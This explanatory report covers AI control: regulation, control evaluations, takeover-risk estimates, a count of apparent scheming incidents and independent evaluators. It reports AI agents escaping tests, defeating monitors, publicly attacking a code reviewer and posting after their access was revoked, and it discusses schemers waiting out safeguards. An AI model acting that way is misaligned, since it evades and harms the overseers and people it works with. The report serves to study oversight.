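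The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. The chapter also comes closer than the American laws to treating the model as an untrusted actor, because its security measures against insider threats include protection against models that copy their own weights or carry out sabotage. These measures fall short of a full control evaluation, since a company can protect against a threat without hiring a red team to simulate it.

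The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has the least legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In corporate governance, "internal controls" commonly means a company's checks on its own conduct, and a company could have excellent ones without ever testing whether its agents can disable their monitors. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

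### Proposals that followed the break-ins

The break-ins of summer 2026 changed what politicians and companies were willing to propose. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a reversal because it included ideas from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, such as an emergency "kill switch". Newsom also asked for recommendations on external evaluators inside companies, independent verification of safety frameworks and reporting of a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

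The state published its recommendations on 18 November, together with an announcement titled *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would replace much of SB 53's reliance on company-written rules:

- The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
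- Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state could limit AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

A verified shutdown protocol would be a real control requirement if the verification assumed that the model might resist. Checking that staff can switch off a cooperative model would show very little. The test would also have to cover every place the model runs. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it overlooked one running version.

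The California Legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Both could help build the workforce that control audits would need, but neither is specifically about control.

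Amodei's federal proposals of 30 November overlap with California's. InfoCom reports that he called for risk assessments covering internal training and use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would conduct mandatory tests, and evaluators would have the same access as employees. The government could block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not improved to match.

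He also proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first. A wait helps AI control only if someone uses the time to attack the safeguards. Fourteen days might be enough for a red team that starts with a working test environment, but the METR staff member spent three weeks testing only part of Anthropic's monitoring and security.

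Newsom made these proposals after several publicised break-ins, and his announcement cites AI models that escaped testing environments. Control researchers had warned about such escapes for years and may have supplied some of the ideas, but the incidents appear to have made the proposals politically possible.

### Research institutes and standards bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has probably done more work on control than any other government body. *ControlConf 2026* describes the field a year before the April conference as mainly scattered papers, some blog posts, and dedicated teams at the institute and Anthropic. Most developers had yet to describe a control programme, so the institute wasn't simply following industry. At the conference, institute researcher Asa Cooper Stickland presented evidence that certain attacks already beat strong monitors. Publishing such results is useful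 because companies have less reason to publicise weaknesses in their own systems.

The institute's control evaluations are much closer to what control requires than anything in SB 53. But developers can ignore the institute's advice. Readers also cannot tell from its public work how many companies have used its methods before giving staff access to a new model.

Standards bodies could increase the effect of such advice. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. If a recognised standard included control evaluations, these developers would have to explain how they dealt with it, and any that left out the evaluations would at least have to say so openly.

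Two of the best-known AI standards are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Both are general enough that a developer could follow them without assuming that its model might be hostile. The standards that European bodies are drafting to support the AI Act mainly concern systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, so they are unlikely to address a developer's own coding agents.

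Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, aims to develop standards for controlling AI, according to Transformer. A small organisation can write a specialised standard faster than an international body, which needs agreement from many countries and companies. But the small organisation has less authority, so the sign of success would be a regulator, insurer or major developer adopting its work.

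### How much academic growth can be counted

The second annual ControlConf, a two-day conference in April 2026, drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy professionals. Its organisers, FAR.AI and Redwood Research, present this as a sign that control has become a real field. They have an interest in saying so, and they give no attendance figure for the first conference, so growth can't be calculated.

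The attendance figure also combines academics with people from companies and policy organisations. The 11 speakers named in *ControlConf 2026* give a rough idea of the balance. Only one, Andrew Ilyas, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is listed with a university post. Most of the others are listed with nonprofits, companies or the British institute. The sample is small and selective, but it suggests that control work was still done mainly outside universities.

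Publications would be a better measure of academic growth, but they are difficult to count. A search for "control" would return decades of work on control theory, a branch of engineering, while many relevant papers use terms such as monitoring, sabotage or scheming. The most useful count would include only papers that test a safeguard against an adversarial model or red team, and would separate university authors from company ones. Courses would show whether universities expect the subject to last, and multi-year grants would show whether academics can work on it without relying on developers for funding. The conference organisers report no totals for papers, courses or grants.

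Academic growth would help AI control most by supplying people who can check companies' claims. The careers of Ziosi and her co-authors show how valuable this expertise is and how quickly experts change employers. One of them worked on their report at the University of Oxford and now works for the California office that receives SB 53 filings. Another has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The public gains when researchers bring their knowledge to government, but regulators may struggle to keep enough independent experts if companies hire them away.

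### Ranking the uptake by strength

The table ranks each measure by the strongest support it gives to control specifically. For a law that mainly requires transparency, the ranking counts only the parts that deal with models evading oversight.

| Level | Best example | What it provides for control |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | No publicly known case | A penalty or order after safeguards prove too weak against a model |
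| Requirement | SB 53, with similar internal-use duties in New York from 2027 | A published description of how the company manages models that circumvent oversight |
| Guidance | UK AI Security Institute; the EU code | Methods for control evaluations from the institute; security measures against models as insiders in the code |
| Funding | The British institute's dedicated control team | Public money for research and testing |
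| Mention | California's November recommendations; Amodei's proposals | Plans for independent testing and shutdown powers, not yet in force |

Widespread use of the British institute's guidance would be better evidence of success than full compliance with SB 53 as it stands. SB 53 ranks above the guidance because developers must comply with it, but a company could do so with a few paragraphs and learn nothing about whether its safeguards work. A company that followed the guidance would have to look for attacks that defeat its safeguards.

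A regulator could require developers to run control evaluations before extensive internal use and to report the results. New York may not need another law to do this, because its Department of Financial Services can issue regulations and could use them to require red-team results in company reports. Enforcement would still depend on officials who can tell a serious red-team exercise from a weak one, and California currently has one adviser reviewing the filings.

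## Estimates of how much control lowers the chance of takeover

Legislators who require red-team tests assume that safeguards which pass them make a catastrophe less likely. The only evidence for this last step from research to lower risk is people's estimates of the chance of takeover with and without control. These estimates are closer to what people want to know than any coverage figure is, but they can be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

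### What Greenblatt's plans assume

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discusses takeover risk under plans labelled A to D, which differ in how much governments and AI companies are willing to give up for safety.

Plan A is the most demanding plan. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project recommends this course but doesn't predict it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would audit each other's data centres, raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s when AIs matched the most brilliant humans. These AIs would then spend about ten years working on alignment and other problems. During the pause, safety would depend mainly on control, which AI Futures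 Project doesn't expect to work on a superintelligence.

Plan C involves no such agreement. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and willing to slow down for several months. The company uses control while it works on alignment, then hands the management of AI development to AIs it has come to trust. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to behave less reasonably than this one.

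Plan B falls between these two and seems to involve stronger action by the US government, possibly including sabotage of rival projects. Under Plan D, the leading company may keep training more capable models while its safety team, much like the ten worried employees Shlegeris imagined, cannot stop it.

Control can explain only part of the difference in risk between Plan A and Plan D. Plan A also provides an extra decade, eases the race between companies, and removes much of the pressure to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. These changes would lower the risk even if monitoring did not improve.

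They could also make control more useful, which makes it harder to divide up the credit. The risks in this table are invented.

| | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 50% | 40% |
| Governments agree on a ten-year delay | 30% | 10% |

The risk of takeover is 40 percentage points higher in the worst case than in the best. Control lowers the risk by 10 points if the race continues and by 20 if there is a delay, because a delay gives researchers time to use the models they have contained. Since the effect of control depends on the plan, a useful estimate would have to state which plan it assumes and compare the risk with and without control under that plan.

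An estimate would also have to state how developers respond to better safeguards. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control early on so that the company could save more of its lead for when its models can take over safety research. Under Plan C, a company with better control might therefore run more capable models instead of the same models more safely. This could still be worthwhile if the stronger models make enough progress on alignment, but an estimate that assumes the same models would miss both the extra danger and the extra progress.

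### A worked example

The following calculation uses invented figures to show how someone might estimate the effect of control research. Suppose there is a 20% chance that early powerful models scheme. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they act while control is in force, and a 30% chance that they would succeed if it were not:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 3%

If control halves their chance of success, from 30% to 15%, the risk falls to 1.5%. Control has then saved 1.5 percentage points.

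Companies might have adopted some of these safeguards anyway. If 60% of the adoption happened because of the research, the research accounts for 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 points. This assumes every safeguard helps equally. If some help more than others, the research's share of the benefit could be larger or smaller than 60%.

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result, and the inputs with the widest plausible ranges affect it most. The table changes one input at a time. The ranges are also invented, but few people in the field would find them absurd.

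| Input | Starting value | Range | Points credited to research | Evidence that could narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that models scheme | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.2 to 2.3 | Alignment tests and studies of models trained to scheme |
| Chance that schemers act while control is in force | 50% | 20% to 80% | 0.4 to 1.4 | Very little, because it depends on the plans of models nobody has identified |
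| Chance of success without control | 30% | 10% to 60% | 0.3 to 1.8 | Capability tests and red-team attacks with safeguards switched off |
| Share of that chance removed by control | 50% | 20% to 80% | 0.4 to 1.4 | Control evaluations under realistic conditions |
| Share of adoption due to the research | 60% | 20% to 90% | 0.3 to 1.4 | Dated company records, staff interviews and comparisons between companies |

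If every input is at the low end of its range, the estimated effect of the research is 0.004 points. If every input is at the high end, it is about 17 points, more than 4,000 times as much. The five inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the 0.9 figure is not a measurement.

Control evaluations most directly inform the fourth input. Even a perfect evaluation would leave the result uncertain by a factor of ten, because estimates of the chance that models scheme range from 5% to 50%. Researchers who agree about how well the safeguards work can therefore still reach very different estimates of total risk.

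### Models that wait

The second input in the worked example can make the risk look lower than it is. If stronger safeguards lead scheming models to wait, fewer of them act while control is in force, and the estimated risk falls. But those models may still act later, when the safeguards no longer work.

Suppose that better control halves a schemer's chance of success as before, but also lowers the chance that it acts early from 50% to 30%. The estimated risk falls from 3% to 0.9% (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.15), which looks even better than the original result. Now suppose that a schemer that waits has a 50% chance of succeeding later, and that developers fix any model whose early attempt fails.

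| | Early risk | Risk from models that wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without better control | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| With better control | 0.9% | 7% | 7.9% |

Nearly all the risk that better control appeared to remove has moved into the later period. The delay could still be very valuable if researchers use it to find the scheming models or to build better models. If that work cut the chance that a later takeover attempt succeeds from 50% to 30%, the total chance of takeover with better control would be 5.1%.

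### Wentworth's case against control research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that control addresses a fairly small part of the risk. In his view, control research deals only with intentional deception by the first AIs useful enough to transform research. He thinks humanity is much more likely to lose control to a later superintelligence.

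He also doubts that deception will be the main reason we fail to prevent this. In the outcome he considers most typical, a company asks an early AI to work out how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't safely test the proposal by building a superintelligence, so they convince themselves that it works. The company then builds one and discovers the mistake too late, if at all. This can happen without the early AI scheming, so a monitor looking for sabotage might find nothing.

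Wentworth knew of many researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% to 20% because they think early AIs are about that likely to scheme successfully. He found this range sensible for that danger, but thought most of the total risk came from elsewhere.

This criticism affects the worked example even if every input is correct. Suppose control lowers the early risk from 3% to 1.5% but does nothing about the risk from later systems. A catastrophe in the later period can happen only if people get through the early one, so:

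total risk = 1 − (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

| Later risk | Total without control | Total with control | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 11.35% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 51.5% | 50.75% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 90.3% | 90.15% | 0.15 |

Containing early AI systems reduces the overall risk much less if later systems are very dangerous. It still helps, because nobody can make the later systems safe after an early takeover, but someone who thinks those systems will cause a catastrophe anyway will expect it to reduce the risk only slightly.

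A commenter on Wentworth's post used made-up figures to compare funding control with funding alignment. With an early risk of 10% and a later risk of 99%, the chance of surviving both is 0.9%. In this example, spending an extra billion dollars on control halves the early risk and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%, while spending it on alignment lowers the later risk to 98% and raises the chance of survival to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth funding, because even a small improvement in humanity's chance of survival would be worth billions. That is reasonable when there is money for both, but on these figures someone who could fund only one would strongly prefer alignment.

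### How contained models could lower the later risk

Shlegeris replied that Wentworth's argument was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but it did not convince him that control should receive less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly useful. An escaped AI could also make the later period more dangerous, for instance by forcing developers to build superintelligences they could not control and would otherwise have held off building.

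He also counts getting useful research from scheming AIs as part of control. If that research helps solve alignment for later systems, most of control's value could come from reducing later risk. For example, if alignment work by contained models cut the later risk in the previous table from 50% to 45%, total risk with control would be 45.8%. Control would then lower total risk by 5.7 percentage points instead of 0.75.

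But control could also raise total risk. If its success made developers overconfident and raised the later risk from 50% to 51%, total risk would be 51.7%, slightly higher than with no control. Another commenter argued that preventing minor disasters could also prevent the alarm that would have led people to act. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to alignment research, and that control might let people catch AIs attempting something bad. Catching an attempt could cause alarm without a disaster, although OpenAI and Anthropic kept developing new models after their break-ins.

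The reply therefore depends on whether contained models can do good alignment research. Shlegeris and Wentworth discussed a small example, a numerical question that would take a person eight hours to answer. Shlegeris suggested asking the AI for its reasoning and then asking again in different words, because a lying model would struggle to invent consistent explanations for the same wrong answer. Wentworth replied that a deceptive answer was more likely to contain a natural mistake, or an error that human experts already believe, which the model could easily repeat. He accepted that the problem might not be very hard to solve, but said that solving it would take more than asking twice.

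Researchers could partly test a model's ability to do alignment research before relying on it. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap suggests using unpublished work, or removing an idea from a model's knowledge to see whether the model can rediscover it. In both cases the examiners know the answer and the model doesn't. Good results on many such alignment problems would make it more plausible that contained models could lower the later risk. The tests would be less informative about unsolved problems, where the examiners have no answer to compare with.

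Greenblatt's recent view of early models is fairly close to Wentworth's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when AIs begin to automate AI research, they may be sloppy and sometimes cheat without being malicious. He worries that the people in charge will understand less and less of what later models do, and thinks it quite likely that very superhuman ones would scheme coherently. If so, the first models may be too sloppy to solve alignment and later ones may be too capable to contain. Control is most useful in the period between them, which could be short or not exist at all.

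Another objection is that companies could use the same contained models to speed up the development of superintelligence, so control might do nothing to close the gap between safety research and capabilities research. Shlegeris replied that one could raise this objection to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, though he did not claim the objection was wrong. The objection is weaker under Plan A, where a shared limit on capabilities gives safety researchers years to catch up. Under Plan C they might have only months, and under Plan D perhaps no time. Again, the value of control depends on political decisions that control researchers don't make.

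About eight months after his original post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early AIs to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Their disagreement is about the first input in the worked example, which has the widest range.

### Estimates as an indicator

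An estimate of total takeover risk covers risks that the other indicators leave out. For example, a company could report excellent monitoring while its competitors run the same kind of model without any safeguards, and the estimate should include the risk from those competitors. Such an estimate also allows more precise comparisons than Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low".

A precise estimate can be misleading because nobody can check it against a large number of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of takeover over some period at 3%, another puts it at 30%, and no takeover happens. An observer who initially trusted both equally should now be only 58% confident in the lower estimate (0.97 / (0.97 + 0.70)). A safe outcome therefore does little to settle even a tenfold disagreement. A takeover would provide much clearer evidence, but too late for anyone to use it.

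People also have reasons to prefer certain answers. Control researchers may want to believe that control work matters, while people who chose other fields may want to believe that it doesn't. One commenter on Wentworth's post described a cycle in which convinced donors fund researchers, the funding raises the researchers' status, and the status makes their claims more convincing. Even an honest researcher can end up with an optimistic estimate without making a large change, by slightly lowering the estimated chance that a takeover attempt succeeds after each good control evaluation and finding some reason to disregard each bad one.

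The same incident can also move estimates in either direction. A forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum broke the risk into factors and updated them a year later, after a series of loss-of-control incidents. The incidents made the forecaster more optimistic about one factor because they had drawn attention to the problem and suggested that dangers would appear gradually. Someone else could reasonably have become more pessimistic because the safeguards had worked poorly. The forecaster listed each factor and recorded what had changed, so readers can see where they disagree.

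### Recorded forecasts that depend on adoption

Forecasters could record their estimates before companies adopt new safeguards, which would make the estimates harder to revise conveniently. Each estimate would give the chance of some event by a stated date if the safeguards are adopted and if they are not. Forecasters could separately record the five inputs in the worked example and the evidence that would change each one, so that a bad result would be harder to explain away.

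Takeover itself is a poor subject for this kind of forecast because nobody could score enough of the results. Forecasters could instead forecast rarer and more serious versions of the incidents of 2026. For example, they might estimate the chance that a model copies its weights outside its developer's systems without permission by the end of 2028, depending on whether at least three developers have published detection rates from red-team tests by the end of 2027. A forecaster might say 6% if they have and 10% if they haven't. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, since the developers will either meet the condition or not.

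The four-point difference also wouldn't be an estimate of the effect of the detection rates or safeguards. Developers that publish such figures may be more careful in other ways, and governments may have forced them to publish because the models had become more dangerous. Greenblatt's plans present the same difficulty, since political will and control change together in them.

Companies could get better evidence by choosing at random which teams receive a new safeguard first, as long as the other teams keep adequate protection. Forecasters could record how much they expect the safeguard to change, say, the number of agents that get around an access limit, then compare their forecasts with the result a few months later. Such a trial would isolate the safeguard's effect much better than comparing careful companies with careless ones. But it would work only for incidents common enough to count,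 and a drop in those, such as fewer blocked commands, would still be weak evidence of a lower chance of takeover.

The forecasters should include people who doubt that control matters and people with no professional stake in the answer. Wentworth and Shlegeris could each predict how often agreed tests will find scheming in early models, and how hard it will be to remove. If researchers repeatedly found scheming that came back after retraining, Wentworth's position would look weaker. Finding none would support his position, but less strongly, because the tests would also find nothing if a model hid its scheming well.

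## What can be judged from outside the companies

Nobody can score a forecast about AI incidents without a record of them, and one kept by the companies will contain only what they notice and choose to disclose. Outsiders can gather some evidence without the companies' help, mainly from people who use their products. Evidence about how well safeguards work inside a company is harder to get, because the company decides who may look and usually has some say over what those people publish.

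### A public count of apparent scheming

People who catch an AI system misbehaving often post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts to build a count of incidents that doesn't depend on any developer. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute paid for the project. Their method had four steps:

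1. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. This gave them 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with an ordinary mistake a less plausible explanation. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
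4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times.

Not all of the 698 incidents were scheming. The researchers call them "scheming-related", and an incident could qualify by being either misaligned or covert, whereas scheming requires both. About 74% had the minimum score of 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. The one that scored 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This behaviour was alarming, but it was hardly covert because the post was public.

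The scoring seems reasonably sound. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This somewhat eases the concern about using Claude to judge reports about Claude. But the researchers chose the test posts themselves, and Opus 4.6 and the experts could agree on what a screenshot shows even if it were fake.

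### The effect of growing use and attention

An incident enters the count only if someone is using an agent, the agent misbehaves, and the user posts evidence of it:

incidents counted = agent sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents posted

Only the middle term describes the models. The other two probably grew too, because during these five months developers released several new coding models and OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents.

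Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for growing attention. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold over the period, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so talk about misbehaving AI grew much less than the number of credible incidents. They had no figure for how much people used agents, so the growth in agent use in this table is invented. The 1.7 in the table is their figure for screened posts.

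| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share of incidents posted | Incidents per session, last month compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| None | 1.7 times | 2.9 times as many |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | About the same |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | About two-fifths fewer |

If people used agents three times as much by March, the whole increase could have happened without any change in the models' behaviour. Dividing by 1.7 to adjust for attention may also remove part of a real increase, because people would post more about misbehaviour if models misbehaved more often. The researchers accept that more use, more reporting or a greater tendency to scheme could each explain the trend.

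Developers could publish the number of agent sessions each month. OpenAI's March account of its internal monitoring gave a rough total of this kind. A similar total for public products would let researchers turn a count of incidents into a rate without reading private conversations.

Even a reliable rate would be weak evidence about control inside the companies. Staff at an AI company are unlikely to post transcripts of confidential work, and people can't post examples of deception they haven't noticed. The count is therefore least informative about the kind of scheming that control is most concerned with. In some incidents, agents did get around limits that users had set. For example, one agent kept posting on Discord after its operator revoked its access. But most of those limits were much simpler than the safeguards a developer would use against a hostile model.

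The count is more useful as an early warning. It included many incidents missing from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. Most caused minor or reversible harm, but a sudden rise in serious ones would give governments a reason to question a developer before it chose to disclose anything.

### What a scorecard can measure

Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index try to turn evidence about companies into grades. To grade safeguards on internal use, graders have to decide how to treat missing evidence. The same difficulty arose in the earlier comparison of five developers' testing, where most entries were "not established".

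Suppose two companies each meet six of ten criteria, but one publishes evidence for all six and the other for only two. If graders count criteria without published evidence as failures, the first company scores 60% and the second 20%, although both meet six. If graders leave those criteria out, both companies score 100%, and neither has any reason to publish its failures.

It is better for a scorecard to count a criterion as failed when a company has published no evidence on it, because this rewards disclosure. But the grade then measures disclosure as well as safety, so a low grade doesn't prove that the company's safeguards are weak. A scorecard could separate the two by reporting the share of criteria for which the company has published evidence and the share of those criteria that it meets. Neither figure would show how much agent activity the company's monitors review.

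### What reviewers could publish

Learning that requires access inside the companies. Reviewers gained much better access to AI companies during 2026, but their freedom to publish grew more slowly. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR could see the model's raw reasoning, but it tested the model, not the safeguards around it.

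The reports on the Hugging Face attack followed in August. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, an article based on Reuters reporting, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data. The researchers said the report kept their main conclusions. Changing the emphasis can still matter, because readers often remember which failure came first in a report and how serious it sounded.

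The terms for the review of OpenAI's monitoring were stricter about what the reviewers could disclose. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. If the summary doesn't mention a topic, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing wrong, left the topic out to keep the summary short, or had to remove it.

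METR obtained better terms at Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. As in its companion review of Anthropic's risk report, it could also disclose any redactions that mattered to those conclusions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

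ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

The redactions are a bigger problem because the evidence is ambiguous, so a trusted reviewer can't simply report the result. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR's own team, so other experts might have read the same evidence differently. For example, METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks,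 so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR examined them.

The study also shows the value of access. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much research was accelerating. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this because, as thezvi points out, the public models alone could suggest that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at its old pace. The results for unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. Outsiders judging control face a similar problem, because the agents with the most access inside a company may run on models they have never used.

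Even when a report has no redactions, readers may be unable to test its argument because the evidence isn't public. According to METR, Anthropic's February report on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Reviewers who visit for a few weeks may miss decisions made before they arrive or after they leave. Embedded evaluators are meant to stay longer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders who watch models develop during training, follow decisions about deployment and speak directly to employees. In principle, they could check whether the company tested its safeguards before giving staff a new model.

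NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR began working at Anthropic on these terms in October.

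Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data should do little harm to a review of internal agents. Legal privilege could be a bigger obstacle, because companies often involve lawyers after a serious incident, which may make some of the most useful records privileged. Excluding architecture could also matter if a future design made a model's reasoning harder for monitors to read.

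Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, started at the lowest level, so "independent evaluators" of the same company can differ greatly in what they can see and publish.

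Six people may also be too few. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave things unreviewed. This is a good reason not to treat a report of no problems as proof that none exist, but a weaker reason to doubt the problems such a team does find. Two people found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and those findings would be just as valid if they had missed many others.

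### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, rather than METR as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies announced the partnership on 18 September, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models and testing their safeguards.

The choice drew criticism because the companies already did a lot of business together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that the two companies had run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An evaluator with these ties might worry that a harsh report would damage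 its other business with Anthropic, even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what independence should require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic funds the work directly, but that doesn't by itself violate the third.

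Anthropic's standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is worded differently from the letter's. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other customers and could probably manage without Anthropic's money, so it might pass the financial part of that test while failing the letter's. Accenture also uses Claude Code heavily, which makes operational independence harder to claim.

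There is a reasonable case for using Accenture anyway. It can hire and train far more people than a small nonprofit, and it knows how businesses use AI agents. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic also agrees that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Companies pay their own financial auditors, but American law restricts what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Similar limits on AI evaluators would address the business ties without requiring a new source of funding.

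David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Scripps News reports that they have given it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR would lose something of value if a company ended that arrangement.

An evaluator's record may be better evidence of its independence than its list of connections. The strongest evidence would be that it published something the company disliked and kept its access. METR has done the first of these. Shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR wrote that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. It is not yet clear whether critical findings will affect METR's access.

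### How much control companies should have

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

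The companies have good reasons for wanting some control over outside evaluations. An evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival, and too much detail about a flaw could help an attacker, which is also a concern with California's private filings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions by saying that explaining the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A company with no control might also let in fewer people.

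The facts a company considers commercially sensitive are sometimes the ones that show how dangerous its models are. Some of the protections under discussion for this information would also weaken outside reviews. If a company employee watches evaluators at work, other employees may be less candid, which may be why METR asked for private interviews. If evaluators embedded at one developer can't work at another at the same time, it is harder to find someone who can compare the two companies' monitoring.

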